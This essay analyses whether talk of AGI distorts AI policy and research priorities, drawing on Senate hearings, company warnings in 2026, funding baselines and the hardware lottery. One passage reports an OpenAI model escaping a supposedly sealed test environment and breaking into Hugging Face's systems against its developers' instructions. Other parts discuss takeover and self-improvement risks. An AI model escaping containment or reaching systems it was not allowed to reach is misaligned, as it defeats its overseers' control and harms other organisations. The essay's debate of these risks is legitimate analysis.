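In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI held by a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of recordings. Leach sorted passages of testimony, most about three lines long, into themes. Industry witnesses, and then senators, repeatedly expressed three ideas: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead its development in the national interest.

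Senators tended to drop the qualifications when they repeated witnesses' claims about AI's benefits. Altman testified that OpenAI hoped one day to help with problems such as cancer and climate change, but that its current systems could not. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Stuart Russell, who had signed the pause letter, valued AGI at no less than $14 quadrillion. Leach calculates that this is 222 times the value of the US stock market.

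Leach concludes that such speculation obscured present harms, but the hearings' agenda doesn't fit that conclusion very well. One of the six hearings was about the future of journalism and another was about election deepfakes. Margaret Mitchell testified at the last hearing. Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and counts ten industry witnesses out of sixteen, but the paper's own list has 21 names. Leach labels eight of them as technology industry and three more, including Mitchell and Marcus, as partly so, which together make up about half the list.

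Leach chose passages to illustrate each theme and did not measure how much time the senators spent on each subject, so the paper can't show that talk of AGI crowded out other subjects. It does suggest another way such talk could weaken policy. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, yet said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." Senator Cory Booker said there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle. A lawmaker who believes nobody can stop AI has less reason to try to limit it, whether the danger is a superintelligence or a program that unfairly turns down loan applicants.

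### Policy that assumes AGI is near

In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, Salvaggio (2025) argues that politicians have adopted the AI industry's expectations along with its products. He co-wrote the paper by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, and he applies its six traps to government. His best example is a conversation between the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI. In Salvaggio's account, they first defined AGI as something that does anything a person could do at a computer, only better. They then weakened this to "extraordinarily capable A.I. systems" and ended with systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio notes that calculators would meet the last definition. Officials who can't define AGI will struggle to judge whether a policy has prepared the country for it.

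Like the AI Now Institute, he warns that people can use the hope of an AGI that solves the climate crisis to excuse rising energy use now. If AGI doesn't arrive, or arrives but can't solve the crisis, the emissions will still have happened.

His claim about timing is less well supported. He relies on the AAAI respondents' doubts about scaling, but those doubts were about methods rather than dates, and someone who shares them could still expect AGI soon by another route. Governments also have good reason to prepare for events that most experts think unlikely, such as pandemics. To show that officials acted as if AGI were imminent, he needed to cite decisions that make sense only on that assumption, and he cites few.

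Hanna and Bender say that promises of AGI motivate Stargate, the data-centre project that Trump announced in January 2025, and helped to motivate a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a bill that the House of Representatives passed that year. The Senate removed the moratorium before the bill became law. The moratorium would have been a serious setback for anyone concerned about present harms, because it would have stopped states from regulating, for example, biased hiring software. Optimism about AI and a wish to beat China seem to explain it better than fear of AGI, since a lawmaker who feared extinction from AGI would also have wanted states to be free to act.

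### The argument from interests

Much of this criticism reflects a suspicion about motives. Hanna and Bender think the vagueness of AGI also helps companies collect billions in private and public money. Warnings that AI might kill everyone can help in the same way, because they imply that the technology is very powerful. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) calls this "criti-hype", a term from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for criticism that both feeds hype and feeds on it. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, thinks a decade of such warnings has mainly made the leading companies richer, with investors adding billions each time. Both articles accept that the people giving the warnings believe them.

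*AGI Hype*, a post on an online forum, sets out the incentives as a table, slightly simplified here.

| | Lawmakers concentrate on today's AI | Lawmakers concentrate on AGI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | Unclear for companies | Unclear for companies |
| AGI does not arrive | Bad for companies, whose products face strict rules | Good for companies, whose products face few rules |

The post concludes that AGI-focused policy is the industry's best bet. But two outcomes can both be unclear without being equally good. If AGI did arrive, a government that had prepared for it might ban a company from selling its most valuable product. In its table, the post also assumes that rules about AGI would not burden companies until AGI exists, but a licensing requirement or a compulsory delay would hold up the models that companies are training today.

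Companies have been less consistent than the argument predicts. Altman complained in 2020 that the hype about GPT-3 had gone too far. In 2023 Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called debates about extinction "an absurd use of our time". Nick Clegg of Meta warned that speculation could crowd out more immediate problems. Both executives were making the distraction argument, and it suited them, because lawmakers who regard AGI as a fantasy are unlikely to restrict powerful models. In January 2026 Amodei criticised the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 but wrote that the world was now "considerably closer to real danger", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A company's interests can't explain why it chose alarm over reassurance, or the reverse, if both serve them.

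A company's motive affects how strong its warning is as evidence. Suppose that a company would issue a warning with probability *a* if the danger were real and probability *b* if it weren't. The warning should then multiply the odds that the danger is real by *a*/*b*. If warnings are such good publicity that *a* and *b* are both 90 per cent, the ratio is 1 and the warning is not evidence either way. It would be evidence against the danger only if *b* were larger than *a*, that is, if companies were more likely to warn when the danger wasn't real. A commenter on *AGI Hype* argued similarly that whether AGI is near does not depend on whether dishonest people gain by predicting it. People who distrust the companies have reason to look at other evidence, such as tests by outsiders and statements by people who had something to lose by speaking.

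### The warnings of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had spent more than two years at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, that this was not a marketing stunt, and that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within ten years. Hubinger's post had 37 million views when Marcus reproduced it. If Coxon is right about the executives, they had been understating their fears in public, not exaggerating them to sell AI.

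On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Hassabis all backed it within nine hours. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. David Sacks, a former Trump official who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the call for a slower pace was a bid for "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage.

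The companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House at the end of September. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that they went further on 30 November. Amodei asked Congress to consider compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, government power to block training, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build the next one. Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

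Sacks repeated the charge, arguing that audits and assessments are fixed costs that only large companies can absorb. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would be a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue but would take half the income of a start-up with $20 million. The objection is sound for rules that apply to everyone, but much weaker for rules that cover only the largest training runs, which no start-up could afford anyway. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and alter, so exempting them would leave those concerns unaddressed.

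Anthropic has partly met Sacks's challenge. Amodei disclosed that it had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. The delay costs money in a race, though it is shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to impose. It also doesn't settle Anthropic's motive. Berkowitz notes that legislators were already demanding action and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal, so volunteering for milder rules may have been the industry's best way to avoid harsher ones.

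The warnings seem to have done the companies more harm than good, at least in Washington. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, found that even lawmakers and officials who favour AI regarded its leaders as a political liability. Senator Bernie Moreno complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Senator John Curtis said that executives were "tripping over their own shoelaces" when trying to sell AI's value to the public. Investors may have been easier to impress, but a company would not have chosen to annoy lawmakers and officials if it wanted favourable rules from them.

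The argument from interests also appeals to people who want opposite policies. Hanna and Bender use it to call for tighter control of the products that companies already sell, while Sacks uses it to oppose new rules for AI laboratories. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, concludes more modestly that the government should regulate AI but shouldn't leave Anthropic and OpenAI to work out how. Companies' suspect motives are a good reason to have somebody else draft the law, but they are little help in judging whether a law is needed.

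### Whether present harms lost out in 2026

Critics revived the distraction argument within days of Coxon's resignation. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith and blames the media for failing to question them. He writes that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at 10 per cent. Ball thinks the dangers that need urgent legislation are fraud, AI-made child pornography, copyright violations and political deepfakes. He cites Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who has said that talk of existential threats may, intentionally or not, create a convenient smokescreen for such dangers.

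Ball's main example is an incident in which an OpenAI model got out of a test environment that should have been sealed and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. News reports said the model had "gone rogue". Ball quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards and mistakenly left the model a route to the internet. On this view, the story was about OpenAI's poor security, and describing the model as a runaway played down the company's responsibility. The researchers who wrote *Stochastic Parrots* had made the same complaint about the pause letter three years earlier.

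The incident also shows how hard it has become to separate present harms from future risks. A model got into another company's systems against its developers' instructions. People worried about negligent corporations can regard this as a present harm, while people worried about losing control of AI can regard it as a small early example of what they fear. Both have reason to want better security and outside inspection. Ball adds that the operators could have switched the model off at any time "had they been paying attention". That is a fair criticism of OpenAI, but people who fear losing control of AI are worried about that kind of inattention. Jacobin's objection that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat also does little to separate the two, because the break-in happened however one describes its cause.

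The argument soon became bitter. In a second article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball called extinction a story that the AI industry itself had imposed. In October, Alexander (2026) replied to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts that AI is so dangerous. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* described Pinker's writing on the subject as "dishonorable".

Present harms remained a political issue in the meantime. Berkowitz cites both the unpopularity of data centres and the panic about doom as reasons for the industry's change of course. Senator Chris Murphy told Curi that Democrats should campaign on data centres and the industry's political money, and should fight to protect workers and children. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi also mentions a recent poll in which a majority of Americans thought AI was bad for society. That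 finding alone can't settle the dispute, since respondents could have been thinking of extinction, their jobs or their electricity bills. Present harms scored higher in the Zurich ratings, which distinguish between the two kinds of concern, but those ratings date from two years before Coxon's warning.

Congress has done little about either extinction or other concerns about AI. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. If fear of extinction had simply replaced other concerns, one might have expected Congress to pass some law about extinction. Curi suggests instead that talk of catastrophe turns an already complicated debate about regulation into "an impossible moral panic". If so, the warnings could delay every kind of AI law, including laws to address the danger the companies are warning about.

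The most concrete threat to protections against present harms came from an AI safety bill that Anthropic proposed in October. According to Curi, it would have overridden state AI laws and defined a catastrophic incident as one that causes at least 50 deaths. Laws in California and elsewhere also define catastrophe by the number of deaths. Biased hiring software and wage theft will never meet such a definition. Depending on which state laws it replaced, a federal law like this could leave people less protected from present harms than before, even if every member of Congress cared about both present harms and catastrophes. Anthropic says it opposes overriding state laws unless federal rules are rigorous, and one of its senior policy officials has since backed away from parts of the bill.

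## When a shift in priorities counts as a distortion

If a federal law replaced state rules on biased hiring software with rules on catastrophes, people could compare their protection before and after. Changes in research and public attention are harder to judge, because nobody had agreed beforehand how much effort AGI deserved. Premise 5 of the distortion argument is that the displaced work was worth more than what replaced it. Testing this premise requires a standard of comparison, which critics seldom specify.

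### Shift, crowding out and distortion

A shift in priorities means that effort has moved. The shift counts as crowding out if something else loses as a result, and as a distortion if the outcome is worse than a stated baseline.

Suppose a researcher leaves medical imaging to work on language models. If the hospital quickly hires someone just as good, effort has shifted but medical imaging has lost nothing. If the post stays empty, medical imaging has lost, but the change is a distortion only if the researcher would have done more good by staying. To conclude that AGI talk distorts priorities, critics need to show that it shifted effort, that the shift crowded out other work, and that the other work would have done more good. Without a baseline for that last comparison, the loss proves little, because every choice leaves something undone.

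80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, is an unusually open example. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it would concentrate on helping the world through the arrival of AGI, which it thought plausible within a decade. It planned "little to no investigation" of careers unrelated to AI and admitted that those areas would be "more neglected". The shift crowded out articles more than job listings, because every article on another subject would have taken the place of one on AGI, while listing a job outside AI took almost no effort away from its AI work. Other groups, such as Animal Advocacy Careers, could fill part of the gap.

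80,000 Hours also stated its baseline, describing its shift toward AGI as a bet that was right "in expectation", so critics can judge it on those terms. In early 2026 it revised its forecast, and it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. The later forecast weakens the case for urgency more than the case for working on AGI. Hype about GPT-3 can't fully explain the shift, because the organisation had ranked AI as its most pressing problem since 2016.

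AGI can gain a larger share of money or attention without crowding out other topics. Suppose AGI research and other research each receive 50 units of money, and new investors then add 150 units to AGI. AGI's share rises from 50 to 80 per cent, but other research still has its 50 units. Much of the venture capital in AI is probably new money like this, rather than money diverted from other research. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that public concern about AGI may also grow without reducing concern about other AI issues.

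### Four baselines

The years before GPT-3 are a weak baseline for judging distortion, though many critics seem to use them. Nobody chose the priorities of 2019 on their merits either, and companies were already putting much of their research into advertising and recommendation systems. There are better arguments for four other standards.

| Baseline | A shift towards AGI is a distortion if |
|---|---|
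| Expected value | another division of the same effort would do more good on average, given the evidence at the time |
| Deliberate spread | it leaves other promising approaches without enough support for a fair test |
| Expert opinion | it departs from the priorities that informed researchers would set |
| Democratic choice | it departs from what the public would choose after a fair hearing |

A funder calculates expected value by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. This can justify concentrating very heavily on AGI, or on its dangers, if enough is at stake.

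Nobody has good probabilities for an AI catastrophe, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. An AI catastrophe has no similar past events and no precise model, so estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the numbers are poor, but a funder who refuses to name a probability still has to divide the money, and any division makes sense only for some probabilities.

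Deliberately spreading research across several approaches protects against backing the wrong one, and is close to the pluralism that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend. By this standard, concentrating computing power in a few laboratories is a distortion even if language models are the most promising single approach.

However, an even spread depends on how somebody counts the approaches. If language models, world models and hybrid systems count as three approaches, and all research unrelated to AGI counts as one, AGI gets three quarters of the money, but it gets only half if the three count as one. Whoever chooses the list has to judge which approaches are promising, which the even spread was supposed to avoid. Spreading money thinly can also leave every project too small to work. For example, of the eight versions of GPT-3, only the largest could usually add three-digit numbers.

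In the AAAI survey, most of those who answered the relevant question put balancing risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. If expert opinion is the standard, this is a rough indication that the leading companies have their priorities wrong.

Experts have a poor record of predicting the future of AI, though. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 AI predictions, which found that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median predicted date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer in one year. AI researchers aren't trained in forecasting, and few skilled forecasters know much about AI. Researchers may still be good at judging whether a project is well designed, which takes a different skill from predicting when AGI will arrive, but their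 careers give them a stake in the methods they already use.

If priorities should be chosen democratically, then how they are chosen matters as well as what they are. By that standard, the profit-based definition of AGI that OpenAI and Microsoft adopted would be objectionable because they agreed on it in private, even if it were sensible. Narayanan and Kapoor defend a related principle, that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

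But voters hear the hype too. If it has convinced them that AGI will soon cure cancer, they will vote for the shift it produced, and the test will show no distortion. A citizens' panel that hears several sides would be less vulnerable, though whoever picked the witnesses would have a good deal of power over the outcome. A national vote also leaves out people in other countries, who will live with the same technology.

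### An example with invented numbers

Whether a shift in priorities counts as a distortion can depend heavily on a single estimate, as an invented example shows. A funder has 100 units of effort to divide between a route to AGI and all other work. The route has a chance *p* of leading to AGI, which has a value of 10. Other work is sure to succeed and has a value of 1. Returns are logarithmic on both sides, so each doubling of effort adds the same amount.

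Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who has written on how to set research priorities, argues that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of effort often has roughly the same chance of solving it. If a problem might take 10 units of effort or 10,000, going from 10 to 20 is about as likely to solve it as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

If *a* units go to AGI, the expected value is:

*V*(*a*) = 10*p* ln *a* + ln(100 − *a*)

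One more unit for AGI adds about 10*p*/*a* and costs other work about 1/(100 − *a*). At the best division these are equal, which gives:

best AGI share = 10*p* / (10*p* + 1)

Suppose *p* is 0.1, so AGI should get half the effort. If hype convinces the funder that *p* is 0.4, AGI gets 80 per cent. If the funder instead believes too many dismissive reports, the underclaiming that Bowman warned about, and puts *p* at 0.025, AGI gets 20 per cent.

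Both mistakes are equally bad. An even split gives ln 50 + ln 50, or about 7.82, while either uneven split gives ln 80 + ln 20, or about 7.38, a loss of about 0.45. A funder with only 80 units could do as well by dividing them evenly, so each mistake is equivalent to losing a fifth of the budget. In this case, neither critics of hype nor enthusiasts can assume that the other side's mistake is worse.

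Under some other assumptions, the 80 per cent and 20 per cent shares would not tie. The table shows how much each would lose, compared with the best possible division, if one assumption in the example were different.

| Change to the example | Best AGI share | Loss at 80% | Loss at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| AGI research has a value of 0.5 even if the route fails | 59% | 0.28 | 0.90 |
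| AGI has a value of 4 because of its dangers | 29% | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| *p* is really 0.4 | 80% | 0 | 4.16 |
| *p* is really 0.025 | 20% | 1.04 | 0 |

Useful by-products, which language models have plainly had, make it worse to neglect AGI research, while dangers make it worse to overfund it. A funder who thought 0.4 and 0.025 were equally likely values of *p* should use the average, about 0.21, and give AGI 68 per cent. The loss from spending too little when *p* is high is four times the loss from spending too much when it is low, because more is at stake when *p* is high.

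That is the logic of preparing for AGI even if it is unlikely to come soon. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can use this reasoning to justify almost any amount of spending, since they can always point to a large enough catastrophe. They add that the harm from too much caution is easy to overlook, because nobody can count the inventions that were never attempted.

The tie also depends on both estimates being wrong by the same factor, here four. If the funder's estimate were instead off by nine percentage points in either direction, say 0.19 or 0.01 rather than 0.1, the loss from the underestimate would be about 11 times the loss from the overestimate.

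The formula also leaves out the time a field needs to recover. A field that loses its laboratories and teachers can't resume its work as soon as the funder discovers the mistake. If other work is harder to revive than AGI research, the 80 per cent share is worse than it looks in the table.

### Neural networks, expert systems and the hardware lottery

AI researchers have made mistakes in both directions before. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most of them worked on symbolic AI. In the 1980s, companies invested heavily in expert systems, which used hand-written rules to do specialist jobs. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say the industry went "all in" on a bubble.

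Neural networks had few supporters in the meantime, although most of the necessary ideas already existed. Hooker (2020) recounts in *The Hardware Lottery* that researchers invented backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust a network's parameters, in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 they had combined it with the kind of network that later transformed image recognition. Yet most of the field took about three decades to accept deep neural networks as a promising direction.

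Hooker blames much of the delay in neural networks on hardware, which weakens the case that funders should have backed them much sooner. Training a network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and the ordinary processors of the time had to pass data back and forth to memory through a narrow channel. This made networks with many layers impractical to train. Graphics processors solved the problem by doing many simple calculations at once. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same job with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

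Hooker calls this a "hardware lottery", in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Symbolic AI had earlier won in this way. Its rules were easy to write in LISP and Prolog, the languages AI students learned, while neural networks were awkward to build in either. Even the Connection Machine, a parallel computer from 1985, was better suited to logic programming.

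Given the evidence available in 1985, it was reasonable for a funder to give most of its money to symbolic AI and a modest, steady sum to neural networks, with some of that sum spent on trying them on new kinds of chips. Rule-based programs were already doing useful work in companies, and nobody had a deep neural network that could compete. But researchers including Hinton had argued since the early 1980s that such networks needed massively parallel hardware. With logarithmic returns, the first few units achieve the most, so it makes sense to give a valuable long shot some support. In the invented example, AGI should get 9 per cent even if *p* is only 0.01.

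By this standard, it was a mistake at the time to neglect neural networks almost entirely, though it was sound not to devote all resources to them. Extra money would have achieved less before cheap parallel chips existed, so better judgement might have saved some years but probably not three decades. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

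The first investors in expert systems weren't foolish either, because the early programs worked. But they wrongly expected success in narrow jobs to carry over to broader ones. Critics were already pointing out that the programs lacked common sense, and a careful funder would have asked to see one handle cases outside its rules before paying for many more.

Both sides in the dispute can cite this history in their favor. Enthusiasts can point out that language models are neural networks, which experts wrongly dismissed for decades. Critics can reply that today's neglected approaches are where neural networks were then. The comparison can't settle which side is right, but it shows how a funder could be misled.

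Developers now test new ideas on chips designed for methods that are already dominant. Hooker cites capsule networks, which aimed to fix weaknesses in image recognition, such as trouble with rotated objects. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialised chips that AI researchers use. A new chip typically took two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, so manufacturers preferred to build for methods that already had customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about the transformer, the design behind GPT-3. One method that could lose out is text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage in steps instead of writing it token by token.

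A funder who sees an alternative approach fail on unsuitable hardware tends to underestimate its chances and give it less money, which makes another failure more likely. This kind of distortion can occur without hype, so calmer press releases wouldn't correct it. Funding tests of a few unusual ideas on hardware that suits them would help more, at a small fraction of the cost of a leading language model.

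### Planning for more than one forecast

Governments and funders have to set priorities without knowing whether or when AGI will arrive. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They call AI "normal" but still expect it to matter as much as the industrial revolution did. They expect it to change society slowly because people and organisations adapt slowly.

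Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, illustrates this with steam-powered factories. When electricity arrived, owners tried replacing the steam engine with an electric power source in the same spot, which didn't work well. It took about 40 years to learn that power could go wherever it was needed, which let them rearrange the whole factory around the assembly line.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does immense harm by pursuing goals its makers didn't intend, a "speculative" risk. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and more measurements could settle which. A 10 per cent chance of nuclear war within ten years is different because it depends on events that nobody can foresee, however much they measure.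 A speculative risk in this sense need not be small. If research can show whether the danger is real, that is a reason to fund the research.

Their policies fall into four groups. Three should help under any forecast:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press
- building up expertise in government and requiring developers to be open about risky systems
- practical defences such as early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers

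The fourth consists of measures to spread AI widely, such as encouraging companies to release models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that these measures could make a superintelligence harder to control, but cautiously recommend them anyway. So their programme depends partly on which forecast is right, although most of it would still make sense if they were wrong about AGI.

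The journalist Derek Thompson had written that AI's dangers justified "extraordinary" regulation, including limits on what companies may release. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, replies that such limits would gain little time because rivals can match the best models within months. It favors helping hospitals and power grid operators find their own security flaws, and having suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders. These measures work whether or not an attacker uses AI. The paper acknowledges that the US government has done little of this, and suggests that politicians are drawn to limits on companies partly because the executive branch can impose them alone.

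The updates also give more weight to the possibility of sudden change. In July Narayanan said that the framework was sound "unless and until" something broke the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. In November Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a new research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improving AI, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They favour a broad mix of defences, with alignment as only one part. They doubt that AI can do open-ended research yet, because expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading systems produced for them.

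The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that preparing for slow change misses the main danger. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and become so capable that arguments about what it can't do no longer matter. If the group is right, a society that has spent those years adapting gradually may have prepared for the wrong problem.

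A commenter on Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* gives the best practical case for concentrating on this danger. If AGI comes soon, few people will have prepared and the risks will be higher, so each person's work will matter more. That work would still be fairly useful if AGI came later, while plans for a distant AGI would be less useful if it came early. If so, concentrating on the near term is reasonable under either forecast.

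Ord disagrees, because even forecasters known for predicting early dates are very unsure of the timing. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives a 28 per cent chance that AI will transform the world during the current presidential term, 35 per cent for the next term, and 37 per cent for later. A book with a one-in-five chance of appearing too late still has four fifths of its expected value, so slow projects remain worth starting.

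How much good a person can do may also depend on when AI research becomes fully automated. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares several dates without considering how likely each one is. It roughly estimates that a future in which humanity avoids an AI takeover would be 30 to 50 per cent better if automation came in 2035 rather than 2027, largely because a small group would be less likely to seize extreme power. Cutting the risk of a takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

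The result depends on what a person has to offer. If the dates were equally likely, researchers who can start now would probably do the most good by planning for an early one, but donors should plan for a somewhat later one, because new organisations need time to use large sums well. People who want to improve society's institutions should look more than ten years ahead. Early forecasts therefore don't justify the same concentration of effort for everyone, even among those who take an AI takeover seriously. These judgements are guesses about the value of whole futures, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to probabilities applies even more strongly to them.

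Sarma and colleagues favour policies that work under many forecasts, but they admit that several are slow and would come too late if AGI arrived within the next few years. They suggest matching each policy to the evidence it needs. Governments should tighten security as soon as testing reveals a dangerous ability, but can wait for actual job losses before expanding support for workers, provided they have already set up the systems to deliver it.

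The two camps are closer on policy than on forecasts. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), written jointly with forecasters from the AI Futures Project, finds substantial agreement about what to do in the near term. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls the normal-technology view "deeply wrong" but allows that its policy conclusions may be correct. A shift towards AGI is easiest to call a distortion when it displaces measures that both camps want, such as incident reporting or better-defended hospitals. Models that anyone can download are harder to judge, because they give defenders good tools if AI is a normal technology but may be dangerous and impossible to recall if it isn't.
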